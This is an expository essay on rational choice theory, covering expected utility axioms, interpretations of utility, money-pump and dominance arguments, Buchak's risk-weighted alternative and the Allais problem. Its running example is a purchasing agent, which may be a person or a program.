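# Rational choice models as norms and as descriptions, and what follows for modelling AI agents

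## The rational choice model and four ways to read it

A rational choice model is a formal model that derives an agent's choices from its beliefs, its preferences and certain principles of rationality. The agent is usually a person, but economists apply such models to firms, biologists to animals and computer scientists to programs. Typical subjects are the demand for insurance, voter turnout and judges' decisions. Philosophers use the same models to say what it is to act rationally. The equations are much the same everywhere, but some people use them to work out what an agent ought to choose, some to predict what it will choose, and some to infer from its past choices what it believes and wants.

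The mathematics comes from gambling. In 1654 Blaise Pascal, writing to Pierre Fermat, valued a gambler's stake at its expected winnings, which are the sum of each possible prize multiplied by its probability. As Buchak recounts in *Decision Theory*, the problem with this rule was that it ignored people's circumstances. Someone who will go hungry without their last dollar should not stake it on an even chance of winning two, even though the expected winnings equal the stake. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should maximise the expectation of utility, the satisfaction that wealth brings, and he took utility to rise with the logarithm of wealth for everybody. Later theorists let each agent have its own utility function, over outcomes of any kind. But few people can work out their precise utilities by introspection. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern addressed this problem in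 1944 by starting from preferences instead.

### Preferences and the four axioms

An agent prefers one option to another if, roughly, it finds the first more worth choosing. It weakly prefers X to Y if it finds X at least as good as Y, and it is indifferent between them if it also weakly prefers Y to X. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's options are lotteries, which yield each of several outcomes with a known probability. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize. The axioms are conditions on these preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four.

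*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. The agent can be indifferent between them, but it must have a view on how they compare. Whether this requirement is reasonable depends on what a preference is. If a preference is a judgement, an agent may not have formed one, or may find the two options too different to rank. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, because the agent will end up taking one option or the other.

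*Transitivity* requires that an agent which weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also weakly prefers X to Z.

*Continuity* requires that if an agent ranks three options X, Y, Z from best to worst, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between Y for certain and a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. This means no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble that risks it. Many people balk at this when Z is their own death and X is a gain of ten dollars. The Encyclopedia replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, even though crossing a street carries a small risk of death.

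*Independence* requires that an agent which weakly prefers X to Y keep that preference when each is replaced, with the same probability, by the same third thing. For example, if it prefers a load of steel to a load of copper, it should prefer a ticket that gives steel on heads and nothing on tails to one that gives copper on heads and nothing on tails. Whatever two lotteries have in common should not affect which one the agent prefers.

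### Expected utility and the representation theorem

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s)·u(a,s)

Here *a* is an option and *s* is a state, a way the world might be that the agent does not control. P(s) is the probability of state *s*, and u(a,s) is the utility of the outcome if the agent takes option *a* in state *s*.

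For example, a purchasing agent, either a person or a program, must choose between two suppliers of factory parts. Supplier A ships from overseas and charges less than Supplier B, which is a lorry ride away. The agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to the port staying open.

| | Port open (0.8) | Port closed (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order from A | 100 | 10 | 82 |
| Order from B | 70 | 70 | 70 |

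The sum for A is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82, so an agent that maximises expected utility orders from A. It would switch to B if the probability of an open port fell below two thirds.

The utilities in the table are made up, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's method shows how to measure real ones. Suppose the parts can arrive on time, a week late or never, and we set the utility of "never" to 0 and "on time" to 1. An experimenter offers the agent a choice between parts that are certain to come a week late and a lottery between "on time" and "never", and varies the odds until the agent is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of "on time" is 3/4, the utility of a week's delay is 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, it would be 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so the measurement fixes only how large one gap in utility is compared with another. For the same reason, utilities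 cannot be compared between agents, and two buyers with identical preferences may differ entirely in how much they care.

This procedure assumes that the agent values lotteries at their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem removes the need for that assumption. They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function over outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Any two such functions for the same agent differ only in their zero point and unit. The theorem takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that a longer list of axioms, about preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, yields both a utility function and a probability function, so P(s) can represent the agent's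 own degrees of belief.

The theorem shows only that two descriptions of a pattern of preferences are equivalent. It does not show that the agent calculates anything, or that it ought to obey the axioms. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that an agent who can be represented as maximising expected utility might also be representable in some other way. Buchak cites Lyle Zynda's example of an agent whose beliefs break the laws of probability, and who follows a different rule, but whose preferences always match those of an expected utility maximiser.

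### Utility as a summary and utility as a state of mind

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts two interpretations of the model's utilities and probabilities. Economists tend to favour the behaviouristic interpretation, on which utilities and probabilities merely represent an agent's preferences. Philosophers more often favour the mentalistic interpretation, on which both are psychologically real. Utility is then something like strength of desire, and probability is degree of belief.

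Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism against the "mindless economics" of Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that choices are the only admissible evidence for an economic theory and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Suppose two purchasing programs place identical orders in every situation, one by multiplying probabilities and utilities, the other by looking up answers that an engineer compiled in advance. For Gul and Pesendorfer, the difference between the programs is outside the scope of economics. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists, for example, use pots and pans as evidence for theories about how people lived. In conversation with Herfeld (*In Favor of Mentalism in Economics*), List also objects that a preference for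 apples cannot explain why anybody chooses them if it is only a tendency to choose apples.

That objection is strong against someone who wants explanations, but much weaker against someone who wants forecasts. It also has not settled the matter among philosophers. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even those who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires should interpret the preferences in the models behaviourally. Buchak notes a middle position, in which a functionalist can hold that utility is partly constituted by its role in preference and is still a real feature of the agent's psychology.

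Okasha concludes that the right interpretation depends on the purpose. The mentalistic one is preferable for description, but normative work cannot do without the behaviouristic one. Thoma's handbook chapter shows how much the choice matters for norms. If utility only summarises preferences that obey the axioms, an agent whose preferences violate them has no utility function, so it makes no sense to tell it to maximise one. We can only ask it to bring its preferences into line with the axioms. If utility is strength of desire, the agent has utilities whatever it prefers, and it can fail to act on them.

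### Four readings of one purchasing agent

The factory now has a third possible supplier, C. When choosing between two suppliers, its agent always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function fits these preferences, because A would need a higher utility than B, B than C, and C than A, so A's utility would have to be higher than itself. What a theorist should conclude from this depends on how they read the model.

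On the **normative reading**, the model is a standard and the agent is at fault for violating it. The usual complaint is that a trader could charge the agent for a series of swaps that leaves it where it started (the "money pump"), but this doesn't show which preference it should drop. Buchak distinguishes two meanings of "maximise expected utility". The stronger is "given your utility function, maximise its expectation", and the weaker is "be such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise". Only the weaker demand is equivalent to obeying the axioms, and the agent could meet it by reversing any one of its three preferences. But if the agent really does want the suppliers to different degrees, with expected utilities of 82 for A, 70 for B and 55 for C, then under the stronger demand its mistake is preferring C to A.

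The **causal reading** treats the model as a hypothesis that its principles operate in the process that produces the agent's choices, so that the choices would change if the principles did. A cycle counts against this hypothesis. A defender can give it up or explain the cycle as an error. For instance, the agent may rank A first but have used an out-of-date price list for C on the days when it compared the two. Such an explanation is worth something only if it has further consequences. This one implies that correcting the list should end the cycle. A rival hypothesis is that the agent chooses by whatever feature stands out in each pair, such as price for A and B, reliability for B and C, and delivery time for C and A. (The Encyclopedia describes the same pattern in a car buyer who looks at speed, then safety, then beauty.) Such an agent never had a ranking of the three suppliers, so correcting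 the price list might not end the cycle.

Users of the **as-if reading**, which economists associate with Milton Friedman, judge the model only by its predictions and make no claim about causes. The model predicts badly here, because any strict ranking of the three suppliers gets at most two of the agent's three pairwise choices right. If the pairs come up equally often, at least a third of the forecasts will be wrong. The model may still be good enough if the factory seldom has to choose between C and A. Otherwise the forecaster needs a better model, but has no reason to call the agent irrational or to ask what happened inside it.

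On the **interpretive reading**, best known from Donald Davidson, we can ascribe beliefs and desires to an agent only by treating it as largely rational. An interpreter who finds a cycle in an agent's preferences therefore suspects that the options are misdescribed before suspecting that the agent is irrational. Buchak takes her example from John Broome. Maurice prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, which bores him, and he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he does not want to be a coward. The cycle disappears once we treat staying at home instead of visiting Rome and staying at home instead of mountaineering as different options. The purchasing agent may have a similar excuse. Perhaps the factory has promised C never to desert it for A, C's direct competitor. Choosing A over C would then break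 a promise, while choosing A over B would not, so the agent has four options in a consistent order: A over B, B over C, and C over A with a broken promise.

This move is always available, however. If an option counts as different whenever its alternative changes, no choice can conflict with any other, and nobody can break the axioms. Most philosophers therefore want a rule about when two outcomes may count as different. Broome's rule allows the distinction only if it is rational to have a preference between them. James Dreier's requires that the agent actually have such a preference, and Philip Pettit's requires that the outcomes differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid. The promise to C passes all three, provided that the agent cares about it. Suppose instead that the agent is a program that prefers whichever supplier is listed first, and that the pairs always appear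 as A–B, B–C and C–A. Dreier's rule would let an interpreter distinguish "A, listed first" from "A, listed second" and call the program consistent. Broome's would not, on the natural assumption that list position is no reason to prefer a supplier.

If there is no acceptable redescription, Buchak advises finding the closest set of preferences that satisfies the axioms, inferring the agent's beliefs and desires from that set, and treating any departures from it as slips. In her example, a woman who runs every morning but occasionally sleeps through her alarm plainly prefers to exercise. The method needs a large body of coherent preferences. Given only the cycle, three rankings are equally close to what the agent does, so the interpreter will have to look at the agent's other purchases.

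### Uses and roles of decision theory

Buchak distinguishes three uses of decision theory. Her normative and interpretive uses correspond to the readings of the same names. Her descriptive use, which she assigns largely to psychology and economics, covers both the causal and the as-if readings, because she is contrasting the description of actual agents with their interpretation. Descriptive theorists who found that people reliably depart from expected utility have mostly replaced it with other models, while interpretive theorists have kept it and redescribed the outcomes.

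*Decision Theory and Rationality*, Buchak's (2009) review of José Luis Bermúdez's book of the same name, describes three roles that Bermúdez gives decision theory: guiding an agent's own deliberation, assessing its decisions from outside, and explaining and predicting them. The first two roles split the normative reading, and the third covers the other three readings together. Splitting the normative reading is useful because expected utility can be a sound standard for judging purchases even when buyers who are bad at estimating probabilities would choose better with a rule of thumb. David Bell, Howard Raiffa and Amos Tversky use "prescriptive" for advice that starts from the norm and fits it to what the person advised can manage. A prescriptive adviser might supplement the norm against cyclic preferences with a routine, such as scoring every supplier on one sheet before comparing any two.

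Bermúdez argues that no single version of decision theory can fill even two of the roles he distinguishes. One of his examples is Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's study of a disease that threatens 600 people. Most subjects prefer saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the same options are described in terms of deaths, most prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certain loss of 400 lives. A theorist has to treat the two wordings as describing different outcomes to predict these choices, but as describing the same outcomes to assess them. Buchak finds this part of his argument mostly convincing.

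She is less persuaded by his further claim that the roles depend on one another so closely that decision theory cannot fill any of them. Bermúdez says a theory has normative force only insofar as it can guide deliberation. But we also assess things the agent could not have deliberated about. An auditor can fault the purchasing agent for overlooking a fourth supplier, even though the agent could hardly have weighed an option it had not noticed.

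The readings still depend on each other to some extent. The auditor can call the cycle A–B–C–A inconsistent without assuming anything about what the agent wants. But the auditor has to interpret the agent to say which of the three preferences is the mistake, and that interpretation will rest on some norm of rational preference.

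## What a normative model claims and what supports its principles

A theorist builds a normative model by choosing principles of rationality, working out what an agent that satisfied them would choose, and comparing those choices with considered judgements about which choices are rational. Suppose the principles are the four axioms, and the purchasing agent is again indifferent between parts that are certain to come a week late and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of "on time" and a 1/4 chance of "never". It must now choose between two contracts. Under contract X, the parts are equally likely to arrive on time or a week late. Under contract Y, they arrive on time with probability 0.85 and otherwise never arrive. Independence lets us replace "a week late" in X with the equally valued lottery. X then gives a 0.875 chance of "on time" and a 0.125 chance of "never", which is better than Y, so an agent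 that satisfies the axioms will choose X. If the theorist is sure, on reflection, that Y would be a reasonable choice for an agent with this indifference, the theorist has to reject one of the axioms.

A normative model can be called "synthetic" to contrast it with causal models, because the theorist assembles the behaviour from principles instead of looking for what produces it. This label is not established, and "normative model" is usually clear enough.

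### Why violations do not refute the model

An agent that picks an option the model rules out does not refute the model, because the model does not imply that any actual agent satisfies its axioms. A mistake in the derivation would count against the model, and so would a result that we reject on reflection.

In 1952 Maurice Allais presented a choice problem in which most people violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. As Małecka (2019) recounts in *The normative decision theory in economics*, he objected that theorists who call the theory normative can dismiss every contrary choice as irrational. He therefore asked for an idea of rationality that does not depend on the theory. He proposed that a rational person pursues ends that do not contradict one another and uses means that suit them. Such a person also prefers one lottery to another whenever it gives at least as good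 a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some. Completeness and transitivity help to spell out this idea, but it does not require independence.

In 1982 Mark Machina published a theory that dropped the independence axiom and kept the others. On Francesco Guala's account, decision theorists accepted it as a theory of rational choice but treated theories that weakened transitivity as merely descriptive. Guala calls this episode "normative falsification". Małecka replies that the term is a contradiction, because falsifying a theory means confronting it with data, and these theorists were comparing theirs with a notion of rationality they already held. She is right about the word, but comparing a model with a notion of rationality is part of building a normative model, so the episode is still a fair example of how theorists revise one.

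Buchak gives people's actual behaviour a modest role in assessing norms. People generally do quite well, so if they diverge wildly from expected utility theory, that may be a reason to reconsider whether it is the right norm. Brun (2009), in *Wer hat ein Problem mit irrationalen Präferenzen?*, discusses a stronger claim, that violations force a revision because the norms need the support of a reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust principles and judgements to each other until they agree. The difficulty is that these judgements are about what is rational, and a preference is not a judgement of that kind. For example, someone who chooses in a hurry may later agree that the choice was a mistake.

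### The conditional claim and the unconditional one

The calculation about X and Y proves that anyone who accepts the four axioms, and is indifferent in the way described, must prefer X. Someone who rejects the axioms can still agree with that. The calculation doesn't support the separate claim that everyone ought to satisfy the axioms.

Małecka argues that economists have never found a good reason for the second claim. Some of them treat expected utility theory as an analysis of what "rational" means, which leaves open whether anybody ought to be rational. Others treat it as an ideal, but then it is normative only for people who want to meet that ideal, just as a theory of altruistic behaviour would be normative for anyone who wished to be altruistic. Morgenstern wrote in 1972 that a theory can guide people who want to behave optimally, but he thought that only a theory with convincing predictive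 success could do this. Expected utility theory has a poor predictive record.

She adds that the normative reading has harmed research. Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski complain that behavioural economists try to explain irrational choices but treat rational ones as needing no explanation, although the same mechanism may produce both. Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans point to an experiment by Peter Wason on how people reason about "if … then" statements. The usual answers are wrong by classical logic, but other researchers have defended them as rational by the standards of probability or information theory. Psychologists cannot determine by experiment which standard is right.

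These are good reasons for psychologists not to base their research questions on a norm, but they don't show that the norm is mistaken. Małecka concludes that science has no normative theories, but she allows that a theory can be interpreted normatively and that interpreting it this way is philosophical work. So the second claim needs a philosophical argument.

### Why the representation theorem does not supply the norm

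One tempting argument uses the representation theorem to conclude that we ought to maximise expected utility. It assumes that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and the theorem guarantees that if they do, we can be represented as maximising expected utility.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) show in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that this argument is invalid, because its premises establish only that we ought to be *representable* as maximisers. We can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, but it is still a machine. In another of their examples, Jones pours a glass of single malt whisky down the sink, although drinking it has the highest expected utility by his own beliefs and desires. He still satisfies the axioms as long as his preferences match those of some possible maximiser, perhaps one who disapproves of drinking.

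In their third example, Sherlock Holmes starts as an expected utility maximiser. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan will do it, but he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although these no longer match his beliefs and desires.

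A defender can add the missing premise, that when an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, the probabilities and utilities in the theorem are the agent's actual degrees of belief and desires. Meacham and Weisberg call this premise "Representation Accuracy". If it is empirical, they argue, nobody has evidence for it, since real people do not satisfy the axioms. If it is true by definition, the norm becomes useless, because agents who break the axioms have no utilities to maximise and agents who obey them comply automatically. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise notes that nothing in these theorems indicates that the probabilities constructed from an agent's preferences must be its degrees of belief.

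David Christensen tried to repair the part of the argument that concerns belief by making the missing link a norm too. If you are more confident of one event than of another, you ought to prefer a prize that depends on the first to the same prize depending on the second. He hoped to show that only degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability can satisfy this norm together with the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that many other numbers do so as well, because the norm concerns only the order in which the agent ranks events. They take each probability p below 1 and replace it with

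f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2

The purchasing agent's degree of belief that the port will stay open changes from 0.8 to 3, and its degree of belief that the port will close changes from 0.2 to −0.75. The new numbers are not probabilities, but they rank the events in the same order, so an agent with these degrees of belief would satisfy Christensen's norm. Zynda would say that the two sets of numbers are different notations for one state of mind. If so, "four times as likely to stay open as to close" no longer describes anything in the agent's beliefs. This is awkward for a theory that multiplies utilities by probabilities.

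Theorists who regard utility as just a summary of preferences can ignore much of this, since they ask only that we obey the axioms. But the argument's first premise was that we should obey them, so the theorem gives no further reason to do so.

### Dominance, the money pump and other arguments for the axioms

The simple justification for Pascal's rule was that if you repeat a gamble many times, your average winnings approach its expected value. Buchak reports that arguments of this sort have fallen out of favour. They also give a factory little reason to follow the rule for a particular order it will place only once. Most defenders now argue for the axioms instead.

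Dominance is the easiest requirement to defend. If one option is at least as good as another in every state, and better in some state that the agent thinks possible, the agent should prefer it. Suppose Supplier B offers a second contract that is identical to the first except for a discount if the port stays open. An agent that prefers the first contract fails to prefer what it believes would serve its own preferences better. Buchak suggests that we can see the axioms as attempts to say what taking the means to one's ends requires, though she grants that not all of them have such a direct defence. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* treats dominance as the most basic requirement on preference and uses it to justify a version of the older theory, in which probabilities and utilities come first.

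The classic argument for transitivity is the money pump. The purchasing agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It holds a contract with A, and a trader charges a fee of 1 for each swap.

| Offer | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Fees paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 1 |
| 2 | C | B | 2 |
| 3 | B | A | 3 |

The agent prefers what it receives to what it gives up in each trade, and it ends with its original contract and 3 less money. If the agent has 30 to spend, the trader can repeat this ten times.

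The money pump works only if each preference is worth more than 1 to the agent, and the agent keeps its preferences while it trades and acts on them. An agent with a policy of never changing suppliers once it has signed would be safe even if its preferences were cyclic. There also has to be a trader who knows about the cycle and can supply all three contracts.

The table also depends on the agent considering only one swap at a time. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) examines whether foresight would protect the agent from the money pump, which depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance and a refusal ends the dealing. If it held B, it would swap B for A. Swapping C for B would therefore leave it with A, and since it prefers C to A, it would keep C. So it makes the first swap, pays 1 and stops.

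Now suppose that the trader will visit exactly three times whatever the agent does, always offering the contract that the agent prefers to the one it holds. The agent will accept on the last visit, since no more offers will follow. If it accepts on an earlier visit, it will end up with a contract one step further round the cycle than if it refuses, and it prefers that contract by more than the fee. So it accepts all three offers, knowing that it will pay 3 in total and end up with the contract it started with.

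Even when the pump works, philosophers disagree about what it proves. Małecka reads it as showing only that transitive preferences can benefit an agent, so the agent ought to have them only if it wants the benefit. On that reading, the argument is weak for a factory that deals with a few honest suppliers. Buchak reports a different reading, on which the loss of money is only a symptom of the agent valuing the same thing differently under two descriptions. The agent approves of each of the three swaps but disapproves of them as a package. This reading does not need a real trader, but it assumes that an agent's attitude to a package should follow from its attitudes to the parts, which someone who is happy with cyclic preferences could deny.

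This money pump argument counts only against cyclic preferences. An agent that has no view on how A and B compare need not accept any swap between them, so the argument does not establish completeness. Peter Hammond made a broader argument in 1988. He considered agents that make a series of choices and can change their plans as they learn more. He argued that if such agents value acts only for their consequences, some plausible principles about series of choices imply the substantive axioms of expected utility theory. Critics have focused on those principles.

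### A rival norm for risky choices

Expected utility theory makes an option's average utility the only thing that matters. Buchak thinks that a rational agent may also care about how good the worst outcome is, how good the best one is, and how far apart they are. In her risk-weighted theory the agent has a function r, which expresses how much weight it gives to a chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For an option with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, the formula is

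REU = u(worse) + r(p) · [u(better) − u(worse)]

The agent counts the worse outcome in full and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of the improvement. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², so a chance of 0.8 gets a weight of only 0.64.

With the utilities in the original table and a 0.8 probability that the port stays open, ordering from A is then worth 10 + 0.64 × 90 = 67.6 to the cautious agent. Ordering from B is worth 70 whatever happens. The cautious agent therefore orders from B, while the expected utility maximiser orders from A, although they have the same beliefs and utilities.

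A single choice does not show a conflict between the two theories, because an expected utility maximiser with different utilities could also order from B. But suppose the factory's parent company tosses a coin after the factory places its order. On tails, the parent company provides the parts itself, which is worth 100 whichever supplier the factory chose. On heads, the factory depends on its supplier as before.

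| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 67.6 |
| B | 70 | 70 |
| A on heads, 100 on tails | 91 | 82.9 |
| B on heads, 100 on tails | 85 | 77.5 |

The cautious agent prefers B to A when there is no coin and A to B when there is one. The coin halves the chance of ending up with 10, so avoiding that risk is no longer worth what the agent gives up by choosing B. No utility function would lead an expected utility maximiser to choose like this, because the pattern breaks independence. Defenders of independence say that the order makes no difference on tails, so the agent should decide as if the coin will land heads. Buchak replies that the agent is entitled to consider the whole spread of possible outcomes, which the coin has changed.

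Buchak's theory can lead an agent to refuse free information, a problem Peter Wakker identified in 1988 for theories that give up expected utility. Suppose someone offers to reveal the coin toss for free before the factory orders. If the agent knew that the coin had landed heads, it would order from B, so accepting the offer gives it the option in the last row of the table, worth 77.5. If it orders without knowing, it can choose A, worth 82.9, so it would rather not be told. A defender of expected utility theory will call that absurd. A defender of Buchak might say that the agent should make a plan and stick to it, but would then have to explain why a plan should bind an agent that now prefers something else.

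The mathematics of both models is sound. Anyone who accepts independence and the other axioms must maximise expected utility, and anyone who accepts Buchak's weaker axioms must maximise risk-weighted utility for some risk function r. The models conflict only when somebody claims that everyone must accept one particular set of axioms. Buchak herself regards expected utility maximisation as one of a class of permissible norms and leaves the choice among them to the agent, along with the choice of utility and probability functions. Consistency alone would not settle whether a particular r is reasonable.

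### Whether there is any reason to be rational

Even if we agreed on the axioms, we could still ask what reason anyone has to comply with them, as Niko Kolodny did in the title of his 2005 paper *Why Be Rational?* John Broome treats rationality as one source of requirements among many, including morality, prudence, fashion and Catholicism. Catholicism requires things of people, but whether they ought to do them is a further question. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden explain in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (2018) that Broome leaves the same question open for rationality. In his view, rationality requires a person's mental states to fit together, and the requirement usually applies to a combination of states. If you believe that you ought to see a doctor but don't intend to, rationality requires you to drop the belief or form the intention, but does not specify which.

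Kolodny disagrees about the form of these requirements and doubts that consistency matters for its own sake. According to Buchak, he thinks an inconsistency reveals that you have failed to believe or intend something you had reason to believe or intend, and that this failure is what is wrong. Suppose there are good reasons for the purchasing agent to rank the suppliers A, B, C, and its only mistake is preferring C to A. If it reversed its preference between A and B, it would be consistent but wrong about two comparisons instead of one. If consistency matters in itself, the agent has gained something by the change, but it is hard to see how the factory has gained unless someone was about to exploit the inconsistency with a money pump.

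*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes a social answer, that rational choice is a cultural technology. People learn it by instruction, and communities maintain it by approving of those who follow it and sanctioning those who don't. The paper compares this with Hadza bow makers, who follow a complicated traditional procedure without working out the physics for themselves. This could explain why so many people find the axioms compelling. The sanctions also give some agents a reason to obey the axioms. A buyer has such a reason, for example, if auditors will complain about inconsistent orders. But communities enforce fashions in the same way, so Broome's question remains open.

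Agents may also be unable to comply with the principles. If we ought to be consistent, presumably we can be, and Savage seems to have assumed this when he proposed to use his axioms to "police" his own decisions. Dietrich and colleagues formalised Broome's account of reasoning to see what reasoning can achieve. They conclude that it can lead an agent to adopt required attitudes that follow from those it already has, but that it does not in general remove inconsistencies or fill gaps where the agent has no attitude.

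The purchasing agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. From the first two preferences it can reason to a preference for A over C, as transitivity requires. But reasoning, as Broome describes it, forms new attitudes from existing ones, so the agent now prefers A to C and also C to A. An engineer could delete one of these preferences, but then the agent would not have resolved the contradiction by reasoning.

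## Intuition as evidence for principles of rationality

Every argument for an axiom relies at some point on a judgement about what is reasonable. The money pump, for example, persuades only people who think it unreasonable to pay three fees and end up with the contract they started with. Philosophers call such a judgement an intuition if it seems right to someone who has not derived it from anything else. People have intuitions about both particular choices and general principles, such as the principle that what two options have in common should not affect which one we prefer. In Allais's choice problem, many people's intuitions about particular choices conflict with this principle.

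### The Allais problem

Allais asked people to make two choices. In the first, Gamble 1 gives 1 million for certain, while Gamble 2 gives an 89 per cent chance of 1 million, a 10 per cent chance of 5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, Gamble 3 gives an 11 per cent chance of 1 million and Gamble 4 gives a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, with nothing otherwise. People usually choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. They say they wouldn't risk a certain fortune for a larger one, but that if they will probably win nothing anyway, they may as well accept a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower for a prize five times as big.

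Each answer makes sense by itself, but no utility function yields both. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of winning nothing, 1 million and 5 million. An expected utility maximiser who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must have

u(1) > 0.89·u(1) + 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0)

Subtracting 0.89·u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0)

If the same agent prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then

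0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0)

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1)

This contradicts the result for the first choice. If we set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1, the agent should choose Gamble 1 only if 5 million has a utility of at most 1.1, and Gamble 4 only if it has a utility of at least 1.1. Expected utility theory therefore allows a cautious agent to take Gambles 1 and 3 and a bold one to take 2 and 4.

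The usual answers violate independence. Let K be 1 million for certain, and let L be a lottery that gives 5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Gamble 1 is then an 11 per cent chance of K and an 89 per cent chance of 1 million, and Gamble 2 is the same with L in place of K. Gambles 3 and 4 match Gambles 1 and 2, except that the 89 per cent chance is of nothing. By independence, anyone who finds L at least as good as K must find Gamble 2 at least as good as Gamble 1. So anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must, given completeness, prefer K to L. Independence then requires them to find Gamble 3 at least as good as Gamble 4, but people who give the usual answers prefer Gamble 4.

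### How Savage changed his mind

Allais put his problem to Savage at a conference in Paris in May 1952, and Savage gave the usual answers, which broke the axioms of his own theory. Two years later he explained in *The Foundations of Statistics* why he had changed one of them. He imagined a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. (His version halved the prizes.)

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
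|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
| Gamble 3 | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

On tickets 12 to 100, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. Savage therefore considered only the first eleven tickets, where both choices are between the smaller prize for certain and ten chances in eleven of the larger one. He preferred the certain prize, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. "I have corrected an error," he wrote, in a passage that is the epigraph of *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022). He compared himself to a man buying a car who adds a radio because the extra cost looks trifling next to the total, then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

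The table makes independence look attractive because its layout leads us to compare the gambles column by column. Someone who sides with Allais can read it by rows instead and point out that only Gamble 1 contains no zero. Buchak's risk-weighted theory permits the usual answers because it lets an agent care about the whole spread of outcomes. The table also specifies which tickets win each prize, whereas Allais gave only the probabilities. Gamble 4 could just as well win on tickets 91 to 100, and then the choice between Gambles 3 and 4 would no longer match the choice between Gambles 1 and 2 ticket by ticket. Savage would say that this makes no difference, because an agent should care only about the probabilities of the prizes. But someone who needs the table to find independence compelling may not find the principle obvious in general.

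Some people can keep both the usual answers and the axiom. Anyone who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million, which may feel worse than ordinarily winning nothing. Suppose that ordinary "nothing" has a utility of 0, 1 million a utility of 1 and 5 million a utility of 1.2. Gamble 4 is then better than Gamble 3, by 0.12 to 0.11. Gamble 1 is better than Gamble 2 if "nothing, after turning down a million" has a utility below −1. With these numbers, the regret would have to lower utility by more than winning a million raises it. People who would feel no such regret, and still prefer Gambles 1 and 4, have to give up their intuition about either the case or the principle.

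### Reflective equilibrium

Savage kept the principle and gave up his judgement about the case, while Allais did the opposite. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman gave a general account of when each move is legitimate. He argued that we justify the rules of logic by showing that they agree with the inferences we accept, and justify inferences by showing that they agree with the rules. We amend a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this was circular, but he thought the circle was virtuous.

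John Rawls used the same method for principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its goal "reflective equilibrium". He started only from "considered" judgements, which people make with confidence and when they are neither upset nor likely to gain from a particular answer. Later he and Norman Daniels distinguished narrow equilibrium, in which a person's principles and judgements agree with each other, from wide equilibrium, in which they must also agree with the person's other beliefs and the principles must survive comparison with rivals.

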